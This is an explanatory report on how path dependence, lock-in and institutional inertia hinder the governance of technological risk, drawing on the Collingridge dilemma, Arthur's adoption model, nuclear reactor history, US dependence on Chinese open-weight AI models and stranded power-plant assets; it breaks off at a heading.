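# Path dependence and institutional inertia as obstacles to governing global technological risk

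## What path dependence and institutional inertia mean

The Collingridge dilemma is that a society can easily change a technology while it is new but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Researchers attribute much of the difficulty of late change to path dependence, a process in which each step along a course makes the course harder to leave, and to institutional inertia, the tendency of agencies, legislatures and international bodies to keep existing rules and routines after circumstances change.

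Path dependence and institutional inertia both bear on global technological risk, which is the danger from a technology that harms many countries or takes many countries to control. Car engines are one example, because the carbon dioxide they emit harms countries far from where they are driven. A cheap gene-editing kit is hard for one country to control, since a ban does little if anyone can order the kit from another country.

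### Too little knowledge early, too little control late

Collingridge set two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects, which Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*: people must know that the technology has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions rarely hold at once. Early in a technology's life, in Collingridge's words, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. Later, control "has become costly and slow". Croy restates this as a formal argument in which people act either early, on predictions, or late, on experience. Early action fails because predictions are unreliable, and late action fails because the technology has grown rigid. Collingridge called the first problem the prediction horn and the second the control horn.

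His example was the motor car. In 1908, he argued, it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution, leaded petrol or the drain on a non-renewable fuel. By the time he was writing, these effects were obvious, but people could do little about them.

Hansard (1908), the record of British parliamentary debates, partly supports him. On 29 July 1908, Lord Willoughby asked the government what it meant to do about motor cars. His main complaint was the dust they threw up on country roads. A market gardener at Brentford had told a Royal Commission that it destroyed the value of his produce. Willoughby also worried about horse-breeding and accidents, and he cited newspaper reports of 932 accidents in 1907, with 215 people killed. Neither he nor Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, who spoke for the motorists, mentioned exhaust fumes.

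Early control looks less easy than Collingridge supposed. Montagu put the number of vehicles at roughly 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles, a tiny fleet by later standards, yet he already warned that a drastic law would hurt many workers, put much capital at risk and damage "a great and growing trade". Willoughby thought the existing twenty-mile-an-hour limit had proved unenforceable on the open road. Changing course would surely have been easier in 1908 than in 1980, but the industry had defenders before anyone in the debate had named the worst of the harm.

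Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. This vagueness matters because there may be a useful middle period in which to intervene if knowledge builds up faster than interests do, but there may never be an easy moment if interests build up faster. Croy thinks most technologies are in this middle period. He argues that knowledge comes by degrees, and that someone judging the electric car in 1990 could forecast its effects far better than someone judging the petrol car in 1908.

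Collingridge attributed the difficulty of controlling an established technology to entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written around 2016, Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, puts more weight on the people who benefit. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable owners and users, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective, so the beneficiaries have organised by the time the harms appear.

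Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, such as keeping options open and choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, including these remedies.

### Path dependence and lock-in

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) distinguishes two senses of "path dependence", which writers often use without saying which they mean. In the broad sense, which Pierson takes from the historian William Sewell, earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. For example, an association that has signed up 40 per cent of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to have 10 per cent than if it used to have all of them. Earlier events matter in this example,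 but nothing in it makes a path hard to leave, and earlier events might even provoke a reaction in the opposite direction.

The narrow sense comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who wrote that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". She preferred the image of a tree to a path. A climber can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the branch on which she began. Pierson adopts the narrow sense, partly because the broad one often means only that history matters, and partly because grouping different kinds of sequence together hides their different causes. The rest of this report uses "path dependence" in the narrow sense.

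Pierson equates path dependence in the narrow sense with increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive to the next user as more people adopt it. He argues that politics is especially prone to this. He illustrates the process with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats, so every red draw makes the next red draw likelier. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two-thirds or one-third, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what level, and a hundred fresh trials would probably end in a hundred different mixtures.

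The urn model explains why early events have more influence than later ones, but not why people cannot simply start again. Explaining that requires switching costs, which are the money, time and coordination needed to move from one option to another. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep an option in place even though people would now prefer another.

Railway gauge is a clear example of path dependence. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. Stephenson's gauge has lasted even though none of the early equipment is still in use, because new track and trains have to fit those already in service, and a line that changes its gauge alone loses its connections to neighbouring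 lines.

Most cases are less clear-cut. Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency*, reviewed the idea across eight fields, from economics to agrarian studies, and concluded that lock-in is a matter of degree and depends on the scale of analysis. Whether it is a burden also depends on who is affected. Large-scale oil palm farming is no burden to the agribusiness that runs the mills, but a smallholder who has sold land under pressure cannot get it back. Lock-in can also protect things worth having, such as a safety rule that is hard to repeal.

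### Telling inertia from other causes of delay

Institutional inertia overlaps with path dependence but is not the same thing. Path dependence can produce inertia, as when an agency has hired and trained its staff around one way of working. But a legislature may also leave a rule alone because it is busy. For example, in the 1908 debate recorded in Hansard, the government's spokesman agreed that the Motor Car Acts needed amending "in many particulars" but said that other business had made new legislation impossible. He reported that the existing Act would go once more into the Expiring Laws Continuance Bill, which renewed old statutes in bulk.

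Scholars of climate policy rely heavily on the idea of institutional inertia. *Institutional inertia and climate change* (Munck af Rosenschöld, Rozema and Frye-Levine, 2014) treats institutions as central to the gap between repeated calls for urgent action and the action itself. *Overcoming institutional inertia*, Fellmann's student thesis on New York City, lists five drivers of inertia from the literature: power, cost, path dependency, uncertainty and legitimacy. That list is a little too broad, because if uncertainty counts as a driver, every cautious pause becomes inertia and the term no longer explains anything.

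A rule's survival alone is not much evidence of path dependence or inertia, since rules also last because they work. Policy & Politics' *Environmental governance* (2023) reported far more stability than change over decades in American and Chinese air-quality law and the European Union's emissions trading system, but noted that this was not very interesting in itself.

At least three other things delay action on a technological risk. One is sincere disagreement about whether the risk is real or how large it is. Parson argues that when scientists first propose a new way in which a product does harm, some people will honestly doubt it, while others will dispute it to protect an established business, sometimes presenting their advocacy as science. Telling the two apart requires looking at the details of the case. On climate change, Parson holds that scientists had known the basic mechanism for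 more than a century and that material and ideological interests mostly fabricated the later controversy. He also cites the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who studied fisheries and other exploited resources and found that when the safe catch is genuinely uncertain, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range.

Another cause is justified waiting. Delay makes sense when useful information is on its way, when it could change the decision, and when little irreversible harm will happen in the meantime. Physicists had such a case when critics suggested that two new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Both were still under construction during the debate, so experts could assess the claim without anyone halting an experiment. The minister of 1908 had a weaker case because he was waiting more for consensus than for facts.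 The Royal Commission had reported two years earlier, and he hoped that delay would bring wider agreement, so that a new law would last without continual tinkering.

Rivalry between states is a separate obstacle from path dependence and institutional inertia. A government may accept that a technology is dangerous and know what restraint would look like, yet refuse to act because it expects a rival to gain from its restraint. Two rival states would have the same reason to refuse even if they had no laboratories, factories or laws on the subject.

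This suggests testing for inertia by asking whether people would make the same choice today if nobody had yet built or enacted anything. The test sets aside money already spent, existing equipment and existing rules, but keeps what people now know, what they want and whom they fear. If they would make the same choice, disagreement, prudent waiting or rivalry probably explains it. If not, past arrangements are holding the current one in place.

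Applied to 1908, the test gives different results for villages and open country. Willoughby wanted a lower speed limit in villages, and Montagu did not expect considerate motorists to object, provided that they could go faster where the road was clear. A Parliament starting from scratch would quite likely have enacted a lower limit in villages, so inertia explains at least some of the delay there. Motorists and the general public held opposite views on speed in open country, and starting from scratch would not have reconciled them.

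A failed test shows lock-in, but not necessarily a mistake. Suppose an old power station, already paid for, costs 40 to run per unit of electricity. A station of a new design would cost 50 per unit (30 to run and 20 to build), and another station of the old design would cost 65 (40 to run and 25 to build). Anyone starting from nothing would pick the new design. But the owner of the old station sensibly keeps it, because running it costs 40 and replacing it would cost 50.

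In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis classify path dependence by whether it involves an avoidable error. In their view, some persistence is harmless, and some is regrettable but blameless, because nobody could have known better when making the choice or because correcting it would not be worthwhile. They count only "remediable error" as a real failure, where people know of a better and feasible arrangement but still fail to adopt it. They doubt that markets produce much of it, since anyone who can see a better outcome has a chance to profit by bringing it about. Puffert replies that people usually lack this foresight in the cases that interest historians, and that economists should care about who wins and who loses as well as whether the total gain is as large as possible.

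The sceptics' argument has a further weakness when applied to global risks. If smoke from the old power station does 15 worth of damage to people in other countries for each unit of electricity, and the new design does none, then keeping the old station costs the world 55 per unit and replacing it costs 50. But the owner's own costs are still 40 for keeping it and 50 for replacing it, so the owner keeps it running. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves list the usual reasons for expecting such errors, all of which apply to a long-lived pollutant that drifts across borders: some markets do not exist, some of the people affected are not yet born, and some parties cannot coordinate.

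### Parson's reply: experience refutes the strong form

Parson replies mainly that some societies have managed technological risks, which would be impossible if both horns of the dilemma always held. Collingridge drew on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, mainly with nuclear power, air and water pollution and the car. Since then, the industrial democracies have cut many old environmental burdens and contained many new ones. Parson takes this to refute only the extreme version of the dilemma. He says the tension between knowledge and control is real but varies in strength, and he groups the better-managed risks into three types according to what weakened the tension.

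The largest group consists of risks with known harm mechanisms. A new technology may harm people in a familiar way, for example by burning fuel whose fumes chemists already understand. Regulators can then predict the harm without predicting much about the technology. Industries still resist, and advocates of control often lose at first, but their case gets stronger as emissions grow and as better equipment makes it harder to claim that control is impossible. Coal-fired power in the United States is an example. By the estimates Parson cites, annual deaths from the respiratory illness it caused fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

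Parson admits that calling this a success needs some defending when 13,200 people still die each year. Control that lags behind damage and then catches up counts as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime, which is a lot to assume when the risk is to the whole planet.

Parson's second group is systems with precaution built in. Knowledge is poor because the accidents that matter are rare and have complex causes, but control is strong. Civil aviation is the easy example. Aircraft designs are highly standardised, competent organisations run them, engineers add layers of redundancy, and no interest group wants more crashes. Fatal accidents had been declining for decades when he wrote.

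Nuclear power, Collingridge's own leading case, is the provocative example. Parson counts no projected public deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and a number that rounds to zero at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, though the evacuation there led to roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. Chernobyl, in 1986, killed about 35 people quickly, and the United Nations estimate he uses projects some 4,000 later deaths from cancer. He calculates that if America replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors and suffered three such disasters a year, fewer people would still die than die from coal. This result depends heavily on the estimates used. With the 2010 figure for coal, the saving is only about 1,100 lives a year, and with an earlier United Nations estimate of 10,000 deaths from Chernobyl, the switch would save lives only if there were no more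 than one such disaster a year. Even so, nuclear power's record is far from the cataclysm that many people expected in the 1970s.

The record is limited evidence of future safety, because a system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has about a two-in-three chance of getting through forty years without one. Parson concedes that a low death toll over a few decades may not settle the question, but he adds that a carefully studied history of smaller failures gives engineers more evidence than the death toll alone. He also excludes two nuclear problems from the success story: the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of material to weapons.

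Lock-in also preserves safety measures that builders put in early. These precautions sit in the equipment and in the habits of the organisations, the same places where Collingridge found the rigidity that defeats control.

Parson's remaining group of successes covers risks that arise in research, before anyone has a product to defend. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA, and some feared that an altered organism might escape and spread catastrophically. Researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory safety rules. The feared disaster did not occur. Almost nothing was known about the risk, but public agencies controlled the funding and the scientists formed a small, closely connected community. When Parson wrote, around 2016, a similar pause applied to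 American funding for "gain-of-function" work that could make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals.

He is least sure of these cases. If nobody could meaningfully quantify the danger, the assessment may have been more a formality than a calculation, and the decision to go ahead may have turned out well only by luck.

Parson also sorts the risks that societies have handled badly into three rough, overlapping types. The most familiar involves newly discovered mechanisms of harm. In Los Angeles in the 1950s, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out how car exhaust turns into photochemical smog, by which time cars were already in wide use. The peers of 1908 could not have foreseen this. Acid rain and the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer followed much the same sequence. Parson thinks that a new mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology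 does.

Other harms depend on how people respond to a technology. The effects of smartphones on road safety and on teenagers' lives depend on how millions of people choose to use them, which no laboratory could have measured beforehand. It then becomes more natural to regulate the behaviour than the device, but such rules are harder to enforce and raise stronger objections about personal liberty.

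Finally, some technologies are loosely defined, and Parson counted artificial intelligence among them. One name covers many methods and uses with quite different dangers, yet people argue about the named category as a whole. A rule written for the whole category can easily restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, or a small technical change can put researchers' work outside it, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

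These hard cases differ in how much inertia they involve. Smog in Los Angeles involved a good deal, since nobody who knew Haagen-Smit's results and was designing a city's transport from scratch would have chosen those engines. Much of the trouble with smartphones would remain even if society could start from scratch, because people would still want them and would still disagree about what to forbid. The difficulty of defining artificial intelligence has little to do with money already invested. Parson expected such cases to become more common, partly because human activity was putting more pressure on planetary processes that scientists had not fully explored, and partly because advances in genetics, computing and neuroscience were making possible new uses whose effects would depend on how people responded to them.

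## How early adoption makes a technology costly to replace

In the 1980s the American economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY typewriter keyboard to explain how a technology can outlast the reasons for choosing it. In David's account, as Puffert summarises it, designers chose the layout partly to stop an early model from jamming. That model soon disappeared, but typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing first on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people who knew the layout, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had the machines.

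David listed three conditions for path dependence, and the typewriter meets all of them. The parts of the system are interrelated, since the typist's training has to match the keyboard. Returns increase with adoption, because each additional QWERTY typist makes a QWERTY machine more useful to an employer. The investment in training is nearly irreversible, because typists can't recover the weeks they spent learning a layout.

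Durable equipment is hard to replace when the replacement has to fit everything still in service, as with railway gauge. Otherwise, its owner could buy something better when it wore out. Spain's railways have a different gauge from France's, and the difference has become more costly as trade with the rest of Europe has grown. When Puffert wrote, the estimated cost of $5 billion had ruled out conversion.

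### Arthur's model

David's conditions explain why replacement is expensive, but not how fast the expense grows. The economist Brian Arthur devised a model that helps show this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the best-known version in 1989. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and must then keep what they chose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and both technologies improve with use, for example because engineers learn from experience.

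Puffert gives a version with numbers. Each person values their favourite technology 2 points above the other, and every 10 adoptions of a technology make it worth 1 point more to the next person. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, a newcomer's payoffs are:

| Newcomer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + *a*/10 | 8 + *b*/10 |
| Prefers B | 8 + *a*/10 | 10 + *b*/10 |

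Someone who prefers B will still choose A when 8 + *a*/10 is greater than 10 + *b*/10, which happens when A is more than 20 adoptions ahead. Until either technology leads by that much, people choose the one they prefer, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. Once A's lead passes 20, everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

In Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns, technology A's lead over its rival follows a random walk between two barriers, like the fortune of a gambler who bets one coin at a time until he reaches a target or goes broke. If A's current lead is *x*, the probability that A takes the market is (*x* − lower barrier)/(upper barrier − lower barrier). The barriers here are −21 and 21, assuming that people who are exactly indifferent follow their own taste. A's chance is one-half when the two are level and 31/42, or about 74 per cent, when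 A is 10 ahead. From a level start, the contest takes 441 adoptions on average to settle. Someone who knew all the preferences and payoffs, but not the order in which adopters arrive, could predict that one technology would win but not which one.

Now suppose that a government prefers B and pays newcomers to choose it. If A is 60 ahead, the lead is worth 6 points. A is then worth 4 points more than B to people who prefer B, and 8 points more to people who prefer A. A subsidy of 3 points changes nobody's choice. A subsidy of 5 wins over those who prefer B but not those who prefer A, so the lead starts to rise and fall at random again, and B has only about a one-in-four chance of taking the market even if the subsidy stays in place. Only a subsidy of more than 8 points leads every newcomer to choose B.

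The government could reduce the payment as A's lead shrank and stop once B was more than 20 ahead. It would still pay 81 newcomers a total of just over 324 points. If it had begun when A was only 10 ahead, it would have paid 31 newcomers a total of about 47 points. Waiting makes reversal about seven times as expensive, because there are more people to pay and each needs more. Persuading people who already have A to scrap working equipment would cost extra.

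Arthur's result depends on returns that keep increasing. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of experience stop growing before either has gained a large enough lead.

Arthur suspected that petrol cars, Collingridge's own example, had won in this way. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs appeared that were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Arthur cited a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional car engine and cost no more to fuel. He added that such engineering claims should be treated with caution.

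### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more important example than the typewriter. Light-water reactors dominate the market, and Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that they won largely because the US Navy had chosen light water for submarines. These reactors use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The main alternatives included heavy-water reactors, such as Canada's Candu, which use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen. Britain and France built reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to cool the core. Other designs used liquid sodium as the coolant.

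In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised the United Nations that America would develop peaceful uses of the atom. The navy launched its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, a month later. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, the chemist Cheryl Rofer (2015) recounts that adapting a naval design was the quickest way to keep the promise. Builders broke ground at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, within months and finished the plant in less than four years. According to Cowan, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, had wanted to do more research first.

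By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Its two main suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had built or started eight civilian reactors in America and Europe. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and the second by a further 4 per cent. A few early plants were therefore a real advantage, though the gains seem to have shrunk quickly.

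Expectations also contributed much to the early adoption of light-water reactors. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed price, promising electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the Atomic Energy Commission's figure of the year before. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. In 1968 the average reactor on order had a capacity of 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor with at least a year's operation had a capacity of only 200. Buyers were relying more on promises than on experience. When European countries gave up their own gas-cooled designs for light water, American utilities grew more confident in the technology, and their orders in turn reassured the Europeans.

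It is harder to establish whether light water, the winning design, was inferior. Heavy-water reactors did better in Cowan's comparison of operating records up to 1987. But the figures did not account for differences in regulation, and light water came much closer when he compared national averages, mainly because Belgium's and Sweden's light-water reactors had excellent results. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had also performed very well since the mid-1980s.

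In 1954, nobody could have known which reactor design would turn out best. A comparison published that year put the cheapest electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, from a light-water design, and the most expensive at 1.03 cents, from a sodium-graphite design, a gap that might have been within the margin of error. Some alternatives to light water also had serious problems. The US Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine and replaced it after a few years, and two sodium-cooled reactors on land suffered partial meltdowns, in 1955 and 1966. Rofer describes the American experiments of the 1960s with other designs as "barely proof of concept".

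Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor. Nobody can measure that benefit for the alternatives, because they never received the same funding or operating experience. The evidence that early events helped light-water reactors become dominant is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they were the wrong choice.

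The early lead of light-water reactors probably also did some harm by making further safety research seem unnecessary. From about 1968, Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, put all his division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. He dropped research on other designs, and the national laboratories' safety research soon shrank and then ended. Shippingport and the naval reactors had by then run for a decade without serious trouble, which people could take as proof that engineers had mastered safety.

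The abandoned research included work on what happens when a light-water reactor loses its coolant, as later happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Rofer thinks continued research might have produced improvements in time to prevent both accidents. That is speculative, but the decision left the country dependent on light-water reactors without a developed alternative, since the breeder programme failed too.

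### Can foresight prevent lock-in?

In the version of Arthur's model with two equally good technologies, it does not matter much which one wins. He used different numbers to show how everyone could end up worse off. A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and gains 1 point with every 10 adoptions. B is worth only 4 points at first but gains 3 with every 10 adoptions. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody tries B. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 points, whereas B would have been worth 34.

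Liebowitz and Margolis object that the model leaves out what people do to avoid such losses. A company that owns B can offer the first customer a discount of just over 6 points, the second slightly less, and so on until B can compete unaided after about 20 sales. An adopter who follows 100 others would gain 24 points more from B than from an unused A, so the company can recover the roughly 63 points it gave in discounts by raising the price later. The owner of A can offer discounts too, but has less to gain. If nobody owns either technology, buyers who expect B to become popular can agree to adopt it together.

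Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the evidence for QWERTY's inferiority. David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on a rival layout, devised by August Dvorak in the 1930s, would recover the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most such claims to Dvorak himself. As a lieutenant commander, he supervised a well-known US Navy study that they judged "transparently rigged". They cited other research putting his layout's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated about 10 per cent, but even an advantage of that size does not show that retraining would recover its cost.

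Liebowitz and Margolis also cite video recorders as evidence that an early lead does not protect a product that customers like less. Sony's Betamax format had a two-year head start over VHS, but VHS cassettes could record for longer, and buyers switched to them. Puffert agrees that nobody has shown Betamax to be better, but he points to research finding that suppliers increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so.

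David replied that the idea of a remediable error fails under close examination and that his critics had misunderstood the issue. He had argued in 1987 that lock-in is sometimes interesting because it can happen before anyone knows what each path would yield. Puffert accepts that staying with QWERTY is probably sensible now, but he notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument that typing schools explain how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but they didn't show that any did.

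Light-water reactors also show a limit of the argument about pricing. General Electric and Westinghouse offered fixed prices and bore any unforeseen costs, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a technology's sponsors to do, but the design they were selling already had the lead. Early discounts help the better technology only if its owner knows it is better and can afford to wait for the return.

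Puffert's best example of real waste is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Van Vleck defended the wagons because they suited small deliveries, and Liebowitz and Margolis found her case convincing. Scott, another historian, later found that few customers needed small deliveries, and that modern wagons under railway control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries owned many of the old wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them or to compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had been replaced. The problem was widely recognised, but no single owner could profit from solving it. Replacement followed quickly after the government nationalised the collieries and the railways.

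### When outsiders bear the cost

The wagons mostly wasted the money of the industries involved, but the smoke from the old power station in the earlier example harmed people in other countries. Arthur's model shows how delay makes such harm harder to correct. Suppose again that A is 60 ahead of B, in the version where people differ in taste, and that each new adoption of A causes 10 points of expected harm to outsiders while B causes none. A newcomer gains 4 or 8 points by choosing A, so every further adoption does more harm than good. B's owner cannot easily outbid A's, because customers will not pay to avoid harm that falls on someone else.

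A charge of 10 points on each adoption of A would move everyone to B at this stage. Once A is more than 120 ahead, the charge no longer changes anyone's choice, because even people who prefer B gain over 10 points more from A than from B. On this accounting, delay alone has also made it no longer worthwhile to move newcomers to B, because they would now lose more than outsiders would gain.

Catastrophic risk can change that conclusion. If a technology has even a small chance of causing an enormous loss, the expected harm may exceed any advantage it offers users, which would make replacing it worthwhile however late that happens. Users still become more reluctant to switch as the technology's lead grows.

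A technology's harm to others can even strengthen lock-in. Puffert describes a study of farmers who could control pests either with chemicals or partly with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field often makes it impossible to use predatory insects, so one farmer's spraying pushes the next farmer towards spraying too. This lock-in has sometimes broken down when pests became resistant to the chemicals.

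### Chinese AI models in American companies

Many Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on these models. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee had called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

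The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove than radios on a tower, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They wrote that replacing these derivatives "can take months of work". The report warns that if the models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

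The companies' testimony suggests that most switching is much easier than that. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the food-delivery company DoorDash told investigators it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, so it can hardly have depended on any one of them for everything.

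Market shares have also moved quickly. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5 per cent of the text that American companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Their share has exceeded 30 per cent every week since early February 2026, according to Startmag's *Why DoorDash, Siemens and Airbnb choose Chinese AI*. OpenRouter's customers probably find switching easier than most companies do, since the service is largely meant for changing between models.

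The market for open-source AI models has increasing returns. By Alibaba's count, developers had built more than 170,000 models on the Chinese company's Qwen family, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025). But Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in new derivatives earlier that year, so Llama's many derivatives had not kept it in the lead.

The general public has been slower to switch chatbots, even though new ones are easy to try. RAND (2026) found that visits to Chinese AI sites rose by 460 per cent in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but American models still had about 93 per cent of visits worldwide that August.

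Arthur's model helps to explain the rapid changes among businesses. It holds the basic value of each technology fixed, but AI developers keep releasing better or cheaper models. When A is 60 ahead, a new version of B worth 9 points more to everyone would have the same effect as a 9-point subsidy, and every newcomer would choose B.

The Chinese models' current advantages also explain their popularity better than companies' past commitments do. Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to an April letter to him from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). DoorDash's chief technology officer said a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026). A company with no existing AI systems might make the same choice for the same reasons. A ban would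 still be costly, but mainly because companies would lose a cheaper product.

Finding the models may be a bigger problem than replacing them, because customers cannot replace a model they do not know they are using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen therefore proposed an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product and where they came from, though even a complete list would not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

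Companies may not switch models even when switching is cheap. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees agree that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But if a model has another hidden flaw, customers or other businesses may bear part of the damage while the company using it keeps all the savings.

The comparison with Huawei fits DoorDash's one embedded system better than it fits the company's other uses, most of which are easy to undo. The data centres that run the models, and the power stations that supply them, are much more like Huawei's radios in how hard they are to replace.

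## How long-lived infrastructure narrows later choices

A company can often replace a rented AI model within months, but a coal-fired power station can run for more than fifty years. Its owner pays most of the cost before the station produces any electricity, then needs years of sales to recover it. A government that closes the station early therefore imposes a loss on someone, and how much is lost depends on when it closes.

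### What early closure destroys

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) divides the life of a power plant or similar asset into periods of investment, payback and profit. The owner first spends more than the plant earns, then recovers the cost, then makes a profit until the ageing plant becomes too expensive to maintain. An asset becomes stranded when its owner has to retire it before it has returned its cost or its expected profit.

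Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, returns 10 a year after running costs and lasts 20 years. It should return 200 in all, of which 100 is profit. Early closure destroys the following amounts, if money counts the same whenever it arrives:

| Closure after year | Returns so far | Capital lost | Profit lost | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
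| 15 | 150 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total loss is the income still to come. The split between capital and profit matters because lost profit disappoints shareholders, whereas lost capital may leave the owner unable to repay the bank. Interest lengthens the period when capital is at risk. At 5 per cent a year, the owner needs about 14 years to recover the cost, compared with 10 without interest.

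Building the plant also doubles what a ban would cost its owner. Before construction, a ban costs the owner the expected profit of 100. On the day the plant opens, a ban costs 200, because the owner has spent the construction money and can only recover it by running the plant.

This changes which policy is best, even for someone who cares equally about everybody. Suppose that the plant also harms outsiders, that its returns reflect all the good it does, and that nothing better could replace it. If the harm exceeds 5 a year, it outweighs the profit over 20 years, so nobody should build the plant. Once the plant exists, closing it is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 10 a year. If the harm is 7 a year, it would have been better not to build the plant, but it is better to keep it once it exists. A regulator who learns of the harm just after construction is therefore too late to choose the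 better option of not building, even if nobody lobbies to keep the plant open.

Closing the plant after year 5 is still justified if the harm to outsiders is greater. If that harm is 15 a year, closure spares outsiders 225 over the remaining 15 years and costs the owner 150, so the outsiders could compensate the owner in full and still gain 75.

Timing also matters at the end of a plant's life. Seto and colleagues point out that an owner has to choose a replacement before the old plant wears out, because financing and permits take time. If they take four years, the owner of the example plant has to decide by year 16. If a new rule arrives in year 17, the owner may already have committed to another 20 years of the same technology.

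Owners of equipment that does no harm itself can also lose from a change. Pipelines, refineries and petrol stations burn little of the fuel they handle, but most of their value depends on others burning it. Seto and colleagues explain this by asset specificity, the degree to which an investment suits one task and cannot readily serve another. An oil pipeline might be worth 100 in use and 10 as scrap, so its owner would lose 90 if the oil stopped. The owner of a warehouse worth 100 to an oil company and 90 to a furniture shop would lose only 10. The pipeline's owner therefore has a strong reason to resist a ban on petrol engines, despite making no engines and selling no petrol.

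### Carbon lock-in

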